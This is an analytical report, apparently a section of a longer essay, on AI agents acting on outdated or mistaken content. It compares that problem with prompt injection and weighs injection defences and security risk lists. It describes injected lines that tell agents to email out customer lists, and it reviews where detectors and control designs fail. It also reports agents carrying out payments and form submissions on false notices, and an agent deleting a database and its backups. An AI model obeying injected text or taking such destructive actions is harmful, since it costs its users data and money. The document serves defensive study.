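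The data support much of this defence. Six of the models Yang and colleagues tested averaged about 53% on the search questions without a tool and 94.2% when the tool returned correct results. Adoption was also higher for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%), which is reasonable because memory goes out of date. The defence is even stronger for the code executor, since a real Python installation almost never multiplies its output by 1.4.

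If a random share of the HotpotQA questions had misleading search results and the rest had good ones, Qwen2.5-7B would do better without the results once that share passed (44.8 − 22.3) / (44.8 − 4.7), or 56%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 21%, because it answers more questions correctly without the results, so misleading ones lower its score more. Real search results are surely better than that for most questions. But this calculation counts only right answers, and one wrong payment can cost more than many right answers are worth.

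The search test was also harsher than the real web in that the researchers removed the right answer from every result. An agent that grew suspicious and searched again found the same wrong claim, while on the real web a second query would often turn up a page that disagrees. Some honest errors spread so widely that every page repeats them, and the test is realistic for those. But it probably overstates how often an ordinary stale page would mislead a careful agent.

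Still, sensible trust doesn't explain everything. The override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change, such as the first animal to orbit the Earth, almost the same as the 56.1% for facts that change fast. If models were weighing their memory against the page, we would expect them to stick to their memory much more often for permanent facts. Sensible trust also doesn't seem to explain why models gave "11" as the name of a chancellor one time in eight.

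The lack of warnings is the more worrying result, especially when a page contradicts the agent's memory, because an agent can trust a source and still mention its doubts. In the example above, warning at every disagreement would raise a false alarm about eight times in nine, and users would learn to ignore the warnings. But a model that has just calculated a different answer has good reason to warn the user, and the larger Qwen model did so in only 12 of 173 cases.

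### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Both of these studies score the agent's final answer, and a wrong answer does no damage until somebody relies on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure harm more directly by recording what models do with tools. They gave five models simulated tools for submitting a web form, sending a payment, messaging contacts and adding a calendar event, and showed them 196 false notices. The model first rated how trustworthy the notice was from 1 to 7, and then the user asked it to do what the notice required. A run counted as harmful only if the model made a complete tool call containing the harmful details.

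Language models wrote these notices to be false and deceptive, and the researchers call them misinformation. Of the notices, 79 ask for passwords or payments as a scam would, which no honest writer would do. The other 117 concern schedules, places and procedures in education, elections and public services. They come closest to honest error, because a school office could send out the wrong date by accident. But one notice on such a topic, from the study's training data, announces that a university has closed and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 pm or lose it, which sounds more like a scam than a mistake.

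The models acted on the ordinary-looking notices at least as readily as on the scams. Four openly available models carried out 93% to 99% of the requests about schedules and procedures. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every request for credentials or payment but carried out 48% of the others. The two groups of requests also differ in topic and in what the victim could lose, so the lack of scam signals may not fully explain the difference. But the result fits the other evidence, in which models do best against errors that look wrong.

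Distrusting a notice did little to stop the agents from acting on it. Gemini gave the notices about schedules and procedures an average rating of 1.7 out of 7 and still acted on nearly half of them. The four open models acted on 92% to 100% of the notices of this kind that they rated 3 or lower. The same gap appeared in the reasoning traces, but here the agents went on to make a tool call.

The rating question made the models more careful. When Kanaan and colleagues left it out, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points across all the notices, and Gemini's rate rose from 29% to 48%. Deployed agents don't usually have to rate a page before acting on it, so the higher figures are probably closer to ordinary use.

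However, the user in these tests asked outright for the action, so an assistant that submitted a form was partly deferring to a user who seemed to believe the notice. Another variant covered both the invented notices and real scams and false claims from archives. In it, the user only forwarded the message with the relevant details and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models became less willing to act in general and not much better at telling good notices from bad.

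The agents had no way to tell that many of the notices about schedules and procedures were wrong, because a wrong room number looks just like a right one and the simulation contained nothing to check it against. The models also carried out 89% to 100% of the requests based on matching genuine notices, as a useful assistant should. A near-perfect rate of "harmful" action on an uncheckable notice is therefore weaker evidence about a model's judgement than the same rate on a scam would be. The scoring also didn't separate silent actions from those that came with a warning, so an assistant that put the wrong date in the calendar and told its user to confirm it with the school counted the same as one that said nothing.

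## Is outdated content harder to catch than other errors?

Outdated content is harder to catch than most errors if an agent looks only at the text, because the text was correct when it was written. It can be easier to catch if the agent looks beyond the text, because the old page may have a date and a newer version often exists. A data sheet with a mistyped pressure usually has neither clue. Experiments suggest that models use these clues poorly.

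### Why an old page looks right

Suppose that in June a clinic stopped opening on Saturdays but left its old hours on its website. Those hours are believable, so a proofreader would find nothing to fix. An agent that ranks sources by authority would also prefer the clinic's site to a forum post in which a patient correctly complains that the doors were locked last Saturday.

The agent's memory may not help either. If the clinic opened on Saturdays for ten years, the model may have learned the old hours in training. Comparing a page with memory can expose a typing error, since the model is unlikely to have learned the same typo. An outdated value may be in both places, and then the agreement looks like confirmation. Suppose that a model's memory matches the wrong value on 60 of 100 outdated pages but on only one of 100 pages with typing errors. An agent that double-checked every page its memory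 didn't confirm would check 99 of the typing errors and only 40 of the outdated pages. (These numbers are made up.)

A recent test of chatbots fits this pattern. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted entrenched false claims, but sometimes presented outdated figures as current. Several gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

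The test can't show whether the old answers came from the models' training or from web pages they read. But it makes sense that chatbots would handle famous myths better than old figures. Models learn from the articles fact-checkers publish to debunk myths, and hardly anyone publishes similar articles about outdated figures such as last year's allowance.

### Why search returns both versions

Many search engines rank pages with a formula called BM25. It scores a page on each query word by how often the word appears on the page, how rare it is across the collection and how long the page is. Suppose an agent searches for "clinic Saturday opening hours". The old page has the line "Saturday 9 to 1" and the new page has "Saturday closed". Both pages contain the query's words equally often and are about the same length, so BM25 gives them almost the same score. They differ only in the answer, which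 the agent can't include in its query because it doesn't know it yet.

Other search systems use embeddings. A model converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, one list per text, and the system picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the query's. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and both versions are about the clinic's Saturday hours.

Ouyang and colleagues built their HoH benchmark to measure what happens next. They took monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, beginning with June and July 2024, and found the sentences that had changed with the kind of program programmers use to compare two versions of their code. A small model, trained on examples that three people had checked, discarded edits that didn't alter a fact. A larger model then turned each remaining change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 questions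 and a search engine that holds both old and current versions of the articles.

With ordinary BM25 ranking, the top five results included a current page for 87.1% of questions and an outdated page for 88.4%, so the search was no better at finding current information than old information. Discounting pages by age cut the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five to 49.5%, but it also cut the share with a current page to 70.2%. The discount probably pushed down some correct articles because nobody had needed to edit them for a while.

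Using a stronger embedding model didn't solve the problem. It put the current passage in its top five more often than a weaker model did (73.1% against 70.2%), but it also retrieved the outdated passage more often (55.1% against 52.9%).

### Old and current passages side by side

Search often returns both the outdated and the current version, so the model has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues made this choice fairly easy in principle by giving the model the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and by telling it to prefer the most current information.

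The table below compares two sets of seven passages, each including one with the current answer. In the first set, the other six are on a related subject but don't answer the question. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of those six. In the remaining answers, the models said they didn't know.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
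| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 70.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 54.3% | 4.6% | 20.9% |

A single outdated passage caused the Llama models to give wrong answers about three and a half times as often, and Qwen four and a half times as often. The researchers call these answers "harmful", meaning only that they are incorrect or misleading. The models did even worse when the search returned an outdated passage and no current one, because they often gave the old answer confidently. When it returned neither, they more often answered that they didn't know.

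Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the passages, which suggests that the models weren't relying on the dates, since a model that compared dates would do equally well in either order. Given only the two competing passages, the larger Llama model was right 90.1% of the time when the newer passage came first and 75.1% when the older one did. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with 42.1% when the newer passage came first and 70.0% when it came last. In its worst arrangement, with the newest passage first and five unhelpful ones added, Qwen gave more wrong answers (40.7%) than right ones (37.9%). The benchmark adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so Qwen would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

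Qwen identified outdated information as outdated only 41.3% of the time, and the smaller Llama model did so 58.5% of the time. Models sometimes used outdated information even after recognising it. The larger Llama model was wrong on 4.2% of questions when it judged both versions correctly, but on 35.9% when it recognised the outdated information and failed to recognise the current information as current. The Qwen models that worked out the right sum and then reported the wrong one behaved similarly.

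These results show that an outdated answer misleads models far more than a passage with no answer, but not that it is more persuasive than an equally plausible answer that was never true. The doctored searches of Yang and colleagues don't settle this, because their plausible errors mixed outdated values with easily confused ones. A better test would give agents the same page with either last year's figure or an invented figure of about the same size. If agents adopted both figures equally often, plausibility alone would explain the danger of stale pages.

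HoH also has two limitations. Its outdated passages are earlier versions of the same article, so they resemble the current passage more closely than most old web pages would. Editors may have changed some sentences because the original was wrong rather than out of date, so some of the "outdated" answers may never have been correct.

The models are old too. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimate that by September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% had weakened. One expired finding was that models struggle to find facts in the middle of a long input. HoH's order effect is closely related and may well be smaller in current models. The tendency to accept plausible old values seems to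 have lasted better, since the stronger 2026 models in Yang and colleagues' search test still repeated about half of the planted answers that reached them.

### The right statement for the wrong year

Even a record that isn't out of date can cause this kind of trouble. Many organisations keep nearly identical documents for different years, all of them accurate. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test by the AI company Seekr in which two models answered 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements.

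| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

In the second condition the models had the right statement, but Seekr concluded that they sometimes used a neighbouring year's instead. The effect is small in absolute terms. Llama's right answers fell from 76 to 68 and Qwen's from 74 to 70, and Qwen's drop of four could easily be chance.

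The fall in the third condition is much larger, and Seekr attributes most of it to the search selecting the wrong statement. The results leave out questions the models didn't answer, so the share of all 80 they got right may be even lower. The search probably does poorly partly because financial statements usually print the previous year's figures next to the current ones. A question about 2022 then matches the 2023 statement as well, and most of the other wording hardly changes from year to year.

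This is a vendor's study with few questions and older models, and Seekr doesn't claim that its error rate applies elsewhere. But newer models have a related problem. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of vague financial questions, looked at 126 answers whose figure measured something other than what the user asked for. Seven models were wrong in 69% to 90% of these cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 30%, so a more capable model can apparently do much better.

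Clearer labels may help, but another result from the same study gives little reason to rely on them alone. When the records explicitly named the entity and plan, wrong answers fell from 328 to 283 out of 378, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Old code and old notes

Outdated code is easier to catch than other outdated content because an agent can run it. In 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, removed `append`, a method for adding rows. Older tutorials still use it, and so does much of the code that models learned from. An agent that copies the old line gets an error message and can look up the replacement.

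Outdated commands that still run but now do something different are more dangerous than commands that fail. The `--clean` option in the maintenance guide is an example. An agent that checked only whether the queue restarted would conclude that the command worked. To catch the change, it would need to run the command on a copy of the queue that contained orders, and then count them.

An agent that keeps notes between tasks might save a note after the restart that `restart --clean` fixes a slow queue. The next time the queue slows down, the agent may follow the note without opening the guide, and so miss any correction the supplier has made since. The note is also more convincing than the guide, because it lacks the guide's date and seems to record the agent's own successful experience.

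A note can also be correct when it is written and become outdated later. An agent might record in March that a supplier delivers on Tuesdays. If deliveries move to Fridays in May, the agent might still promise a customer a Wednesday collection in September. Since the note already contains a delivery day, the agent has no reason to search for one. If the note included its source and the date the agent read it, the agent could at least see that the information was six months old.

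### What a date can tell an agent

How much a page's age matters depends on how fast its subject changes. If a kind of fact changes at a constant average rate of λ times a year, and a page was correct when written, the chance that nothing has changed after t years is e^(−λt). Suppose clinics change their opening hours every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and a certain building rule changes every twenty (λ = 0.05). A three-year-old page about the hours then has a 22% chance of still being correct, and one about the rule has an 86% chance. A search engine that penalized both pages equally for their age would rank the hours page too high or the rule page too low. Agents need the date most for fast-changing facts, and they also adopt planted errors about these facts most often.

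A publication date shows when a text came out but doesn't guarantee that its claims still hold. Among other experiments, Queen and Zou repeated a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. In the repeat, two recent models given the same prompts rarely made up references. The 2023 study is correctly dated and accurately reports what the researchers found, but an agent that used it to describe today's chatbots would mislead its user.

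A paper's standing can also change while its publication date stays the same, for instance when a journal retracts it. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* reports that AI research tools handle retractions inconsistently. In one test, scite.ai's assistant readily used a paper flagged as retracted, but in another it would not bring up a retracted paper even when the search was narrowed to the right year and publication. An agent that needs to account for retractions has to look for the notices itself.

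The last-edited date, which HoH gave its models, can make a page seem more or less current than it is. If the clinic's web designer changes the logo in September, the page with the Saturday hours may get a September date even though nobody has checked the hours since spring. A correct page may have an old date because it hasn't needed editing for years.

Version numbers are often more useful for software, because they identify which version of the system an instruction describes. A version number on the maintenance guide would have helped only if the agent also knew that the company was running version 5, which it could have learned by querying the live system. With both numbers, the agent could have spotted the mismatch without knowing anything about log files or orders.

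Expiry dates work well when the publisher has already scheduled the change. A railway can print "valid until 12 December" on a timetable because it knows when the next one starts. The clinic couldn't have done this in spring if it hadn't yet decided to close on Saturdays. It could only have added a review date, after which an agent should confirm the hours before relying on them. A review date in December would still have left the page wrong but apparently valid for six months.

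Even with perfect dates, an agent has to work out which version a question calls for. Under the rule in *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned US Treasury records, an agent should use the latest revision when several documents report the same figure, unless the question specifies an exact date or document. A revised figure for 1941 is usually the better estimate of what the government spent that year, but someone who asks what the 1941 statement reported needs the original.

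The newest page can also be the wrong one to use. If the company in the maintenance guide example had stayed on version 4, the old page would be correct and the newest guide would describe the wrong system. A tax office may publish the 2027 allowance before people have filed their 2026 returns, which makes its newest page wrong for those returns. A new page may also repeat old information, such as a travel blogger's post from yesterday that copies last year's railway timetable.

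## Why do defences against prompt injection not catch it?

Most defences against prompt injection check whether a text contains instructions the agent shouldn't follow. The old maintenance guide contains an instruction that the employee asked the agent to follow, so these defences let it through. Other defences limit what an agent can do or make its actions reversible. These also reduce the harm from honest errors, because they don't depend on why the agent acted.

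The table shows how five kinds of defence would handle three versions of the guide, assuming each defence does its own job perfectly. One version has a hidden line telling AI systems to email out the customer list, one has a command that a rival edited so that it deletes orders, and one has the stale `restart --clean`.

| Defence | Hidden line | Rival's edit | Stale command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
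| Ranking instructions by who gave them | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Detecting malicious text | Stops it | Usually lets it through | Lets it through |
| Separating instructions from data | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Restricting where data may flow | Stops the email | Usually lets it through | Usually lets it through |
| Authenticating the source | Stops it if the supplier signed the page before the change | Stops it on the same condition | Lets it through |

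### Ranking instructions by who gave them

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes an instruction hierarchy as training a model to prioritise instructions from more privileged parties. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, the model collects candidate instructions from OpenAI's own rules and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction or that a later message at the same level replaces. Instructions in tool outputs and quoted text don't count unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

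The employee delegated that authority by telling the agent to follow the guide. The guide's command also doesn't conflict with any other instruction, because the employee wants the queue restarted and the guide explains how. Even a developer's rule against deleting orders would not have helped by itself, since the agent would notice a conflict only if it knew what `--clean` does in version 5.

In October 2025 OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The restart fails the second condition because it deletes four hundred orders. But an agent can apply that condition only to side effects it foresees, and this agent had no reason to expect the deletion.

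### Detecting malicious text

*PromptArmor* (2025) describes a detector that uses an ordinary language model to look for injected prompts in incoming data, removes any it finds, and passes on the rest. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences, includes a filter that checks whether a text is "attempting to override instructions or inject malicious behavior into an AI assistant". The maintenance guide does neither, so the filter would not flag it if it worked correctly.

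Better detectors of this kind won't help. Researchers judge them partly by how often they wrongly flag clean texts, and a guide with an outdated command but no injected prompt is a clean text. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* reports that PIGuard's developers trained the detector specifically to raise fewer false alarms. They also released a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, so that others could measure the problem. An oversensitive detector might have blocked the maintenance guide by accident, but this work makes such accidents rarer.

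Another defence rewrites incoming text before the agent reads it. The version in *INFUSE* asks a model for neutral, factual information but tells it to leave code, file paths and numbers exactly as they are. This makes sense, since changing a command could break the task, but it also means that `restart --clean` would survive, as would the 50 that a technician typed instead of 5.0. A rewrite might even make a poor source look more reliable, for example by turning a forum user's "I'd guess a capful" into "use one capful".

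*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* reviews TaskShield, which compares each instruction and tool call with the user's goal instead of looking for malicious wording. TaskShield can block an email that has nothing to do with restarting a queue, but it would let the stale command through because that command is about restarting the queue.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that one way of marking untrusted text cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%, but that current defences check for instructions and largely miss false claims that contain none.

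### Separating instructions from data

A detector can miss an attack, so other defences try to make the model ignore instructions in outside data. Some mark or transform untrusted text so that the model won't mistake it for an instruction. Others put the user's request and outside data in separate channels and train the model to follow instructions only from the user's channel. *SecOPD* (2026) defines the goal as using external data as context without treating instructions inside it as commands.

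Many honest errors contain no instruction. If a clinic's page wrongly lists Saturday hours, an agent that perfectly separates instructions from data still reads the hours as data and books the taxi. Its designers want it to use the page as context.

The maintenance guide does contain an instruction, but separating instructions from data probably wouldn't stop a useful agent from running the old command. The agent could treat the guide as information about how to restart the queue and decide to restart it that way. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside data wouldn't run the command just because the guide told it to, but it also couldn't follow a correct guide.

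*SecPO* (2026) trains models to resist injection and assumes that someone has told the agent which inputs to trust. It excludes from its definition of the problem cases where the agent must work this out from context, and cases where the agent should follow instructions in data because they fit the user's request. This scope is reasonable for research on attacks, but it leaves out any task in which a user asks an agent to follow a manual.

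### Restricting where data may flow

A stricter design keeps untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. CaMeL, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* rates as one of the strongest systems of this type, works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and applies policies about where it may go. A hidden line in a web page therefore can't add a step to the plan or send the customer list to a stranger.

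For the restart, the plan might be to open the guide, run the command it lists and report back. The guide supplies the command without changing the plan, and whether the command runs depends on the policy. A policy that protects secrets would allow it, because no secret leaves the company. A policy that keeps outside text from ever reaching the command line would protect the orders, but it would also block the correct command from the version 5 guide.

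The paper acknowledges that an agent planning without seeing untrusted content can't do much when its decisions must depend on what it reads, and that letting the content back into the planning reintroduces the risk of injection.

Flow restrictions catch some honest errors, mainly when the harm would be a leak. Suppose the guide says to send error logs to a support address that the supplier has given up and someone else now owns. A policy that allows email only to approved addresses would block the message, whether an attacker planted the address or the writer forgot to update it. The policy would fail if the company had copied the address from the guide into its approved list.

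### Authenticating the source

A digital signature lets a reader check that a particular publisher issued a document and that nobody has changed it since. If the supplier signed its guides, a rival who got into the website but didn't have the signing key couldn't edit the command without breaking the signature. But the stale guide would have a valid signature, because the supplier did publish it and nobody has changed it. Signing could even make matters worse if the agent took a valid signature as a reason to skip other checks.

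Authentication is more useful when the error was introduced during copying. An agent that accepted only timetables signed by the railway would reject the one the travel blogger reposted after a summarising tool had garbled it. Signatures can also cover a version number or an expiry date, which then can't be lost or altered on the way to the agent. But the publisher still has to supply the right number or date, and the supplier in our example had overlooked the page.

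### All four security conditions met

A system could meet a much more ambitious security standard and still delete the orders. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* sets four conditions for an agent's actions to reflect the user's intent, and argues that together they block every way an attacker could corrupt those actions. Here is whether the restart meets each one.

1. Instruction Integrity requires every action to trace back to an authenticated user. The restart passes because, as noted earlier, "follow this recipe" authorises the recipe's steps within the scope the user set.
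2. Data Flow Integrity requires sensitive data to stay away from unauthorised destinations. The agent sent no data anywhere.
3. Judgment Integrity requires the agent's decisions to withstand manipulation by untrusted data. Nobody manipulated anything.
4. Tool Integrity requires software to do only what its documentation describes. Version 5 deletes waiting orders when given `--clean`, as its current documentation presumably states.

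One could object to the first verdict that the deletion fell outside the delegated scope, because the employee asked for a restart and would never have agreed to lose the orders. That seems right about what the employee wanted. But a system could enforce this limit only if it knew that the command deletes orders, and the only document it has read doesn't mention this.

The paper defines Judgment Integrity with an equation, which shows why it misses false content. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data the agent must read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be any addition to the data that doesn't change the right answer, such as a line of self-praise in a paper under review. The condition is

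J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ means the data with the addition. Now let d be the stale guide. The agent runs `restart --clean` with or without an added line of advertising, so both sides are equal and the condition holds. The equation compares the agent's decision on a page with its decision on a slightly different page, and never with the truth.

If the stale command counted as the δ, added to an otherwise correct guide, the agent would have to be immune to every false statement on a page, even when that page is its only evidence. It would need to know the answer before it read the page. The stale command does fit as a δ in one sense, because an old instruction doesn't change how version 5 behaves and so doesn't change the right answer. The paper calls Judgment Integrity the least developed of the four conditions, because in many tasks the untrusted data is the evidence that the agent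 has to judge.

Tool Integrity comes closest to catching the problem. If the outdated guide is the only documentation a testing system has, deleting orders is undocumented behaviour, which violates the condition even though nobody designed the software to do harm. The paper suggests running tools in a monitored environment and comparing their behaviour with their documentation. This test is meant to detect malicious tools, but it could also expose an outdated guide, provided the test queue contained some orders.

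### Obedience and belief in the developers' rules

OpenAI published its newest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The changes include an update to the chain of command, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, so the rule that tool outputs and quoted text have no authority of their own presumably still stands.

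That rule governs obedience only. OpenAI covers accuracy separately, through general duties such as avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

A new example in the document comes closer to addressing whether a model should believe what it reads. A user asks for chicken pad thai for under $20, and the model can see an old order confirmation that includes the user's note about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI recommends that the model find a restaurant, mention the old note and ask whether to tell the restaurant about the allergy. OpenAI marks both ignoring the note and acting on it silently as bad. It objects to silent use on privacy grounds, not because the note might be wrong, but asking the user would also reveal if the allergy record was out of date.

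OpenAI's list of risks has no obvious category for honest errors. According to thezvi, the new categories are third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Nobody manipulated the agent that deleted the orders, the employee's request was harmless, and the mistake came from the supplier. The deletion would probably count as a failure of the model, which seems fair if the agent could have checked the version and didn't.

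Anthropic's constitution covers both obedience and belief in one passage about "conversational inputs", which include documents, search results and tool results. The rule about instructions is about obedience, and the advice on which tools and websites to trust is about belief. When one instance of Claude uses another as a sub-agent, the report that comes back is also a conversational input, so the first instance should evaluate it and not just obey it.

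Anthropic gives Claude a firm rule about obeying instructions in third-party content, but leaves what to believe mostly to Claude's judgement. Its general view of rules partly explains the difference. It thinks firm rules make most sense when errors would be very harmful, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when having no rule would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The last reason applies strongly to injected instructions and hardly at all to a page that someone forgot to update. But the other two can also apply to belief. Deleting a company's orders is very harmful, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested repeated most of the plausible errors in their search results. A firm rule for a few dangerous actions, such as always confirming the manual's version before running a command from it, would fit Anthropic's reasoning.

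Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### Protections that carry over

Some protections presented as defences against injection work just as well against honest errors, because they don't depend on finding an attacker. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends giving agents only the tools and access that their task requires, checking every tool call against the user's permissions, and requiring human approval for payments and destructive operations.

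In the made-up figures from the first section, honest errors cause harm in 45 of every 10,000 retrievals. Suppose attacks add another 15. A perfect defence against injection would still leave 45, while a safeguard that catches half of all 60 harmful actions would leave 30. More generally, if honest errors cause H harms and attacks cause A, the safeguard prevents (H + A)/2 and the perfect defence prevents A, so the safeguard prevents more whenever H is larger than A. This comparison treats all harms as equally bad and assumes that the safeguard works equally well on both kinds. It may work less well on attacks, because attackers can look for the actions it misses.

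Limited permissions would have saved the orders if the agent had been unable to delete them. This is harder than it sounds because the agent never issued a separate delete command. It restarted the queue, and the queue deleted the orders using its own access. Permission to run `restart` would have allowed this unless it also restricted the command's options. Progent, another system that *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* reviews, lets a company write rules this detailed about tool calls, and a rule that allowed only `restart` without options would have worked.

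A sandbox, which confines an agent to part of a computer system, limits how far a mistake can spread. But it can't prevent harm through actions the agent has permission to take, as the same paper points out. To restart the queue, the agent needs access to both the queue and the orders.

Human approval helps only if the person can see what the action will do. If a screen asks the employee to confirm `restart --clean`, the employee may look at the guide, find the same command and click yes. Alexey Grigorev, whose agent deleted his course platform, allowed the deletion because the agent's explanation sounded logical. A message that read "this will delete 400 waiting orders" would be much more useful, but the system has to work out that number first. It also has to know that the command is destructive. If the company wrote its list of destructive commands from the version 4 manual, `restart --clean`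 won't be on it, and the approval screen won't appear. This is a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a cause.

Since September 2025, OpenAI has had a rule that a model should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and cause as little disruption as possible. The October 2026 revision moved this rule from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level. A user can now explicitly tell the model to set the rule aside, so a company that wants it to hold for every employee would be wise to enforce it outside the model. According to Infobae, the revision also gives clearer guidance on what the user has authorised.

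Backups are probably the most dependable of these protections because they work even when nobody suspects a problem. If the company's software had copied the waiting orders before every restart, the employee could have restored them in minutes without first finding out what `--clean` does. The copy has to be somewhere the agent's command can't reach. The deletion that removed Grigorev's database also removed his automatic backups.

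## Do threat models built around attackers undercount these harms?

Threat models built around attackers do undercount these harms, although newer risk lists leave more room for honest errors than older ones. A threat model describes who might harm a system, how, and what the defenders want to protect. The four hundred orders were deleted because the supplier forgot to update a page, which makes the loss hard to place in such a model. If a rival had written the command that deleted them, a security team could place every step of the same loss.

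### Where the stale command would go on a risk list

A risk register lists what could go wrong with a system, usually with a remedy for each item. If a team copies its items from a public list, its register leaves out the same risks as that list.

Not every risk register starts from an adversary. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), has an entry for harm without an attacker. That entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, gives the example of a medical chatbot whose poor information harms patients and gets the company sued.

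But the 2025 entry attributes the fault to the model. OWASP names hallucination as a major cause, along with biased training data and incomplete information, and its first remedy is to use RAG to retrieve verified information from trusted databases. A team could follow this advice by connecting its agent to the supplier's documentation and consider the risk dealt with, even though the agent could then retrieve the stale guide.

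The August 2026 edition comes closer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry now covers incorrect information credible enough to influence an agent's action. OWASP also recommends grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them, which would have saved the orders. The causes the magazine mentions are still hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data, and they don't include outdated documents.

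However, OWASP intends this list for models that serve as components inside an application. Once a model has tools, memory and the power to act, a separate agentic list applies, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains. None of the ten headings on the agentic list is misinformation. The closest are these:

- Memory and context poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes this as the work of adversaries who plant false knowledge.
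- Tool misuse. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the causes as ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs. Only the privileges fit the restart.
- Cascading failures, in which one agent's errors spread to others. This needs no attacker and would suit an old timetable that a search agent passes to a booking agent. It is a poor fit for one agent that reads one page and runs one command.

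OWASP wants teams to use both lists, so a careful team would still see misinformation listed. But a team that read only the list for agents would not find it under that name.

Researchers can also end up classifying honest error as an attack when they map one list of risks to another. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) match each of OWASP's 2025 risks to an older category of web security. They match misinformation to "Content Manipulation and Social Engineering", both of which are usually deliberate. They found no equivalent for it in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws, because the problem comes from what models generate and not from a traditional programming mistake. That's a fair reason, but it means a team that tracks its work by CWE number has no number for misinformation.

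### NIST and Google DeepMind

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) covers attacks through hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a system. Read literally, the last category includes the deleted orders, because they were no longer available even though nobody had compromised the agent. But NIST's examples are models that game their specifications or pursue the wrong objectives, and the agent that restarted the queue did neither.

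In its comments, Anthropic (2026) argued that NIST's existing security guidance recognises only outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse a system. One NIST document defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and its seven examples all begin with "an attacker". A footnote in another document excludes accidental harms to public safety. Anthropic considers each boundary reasonable on its own, but objects that together they leave out a working agent that does harm within its permissions, which it calls "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions.

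Even Anthropic's main examples don't involve a wrong source. In one, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a certain person. The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Anthropic describes the problem of stale facts well later on, but under the name of an attack, memory poisoning. An agent may save a stale fact on its own and treat it as settled, or an attacker may plant one. Anthropic points out that both lead to the same failure, because the scanners cleared the input long before the agent acted on it.

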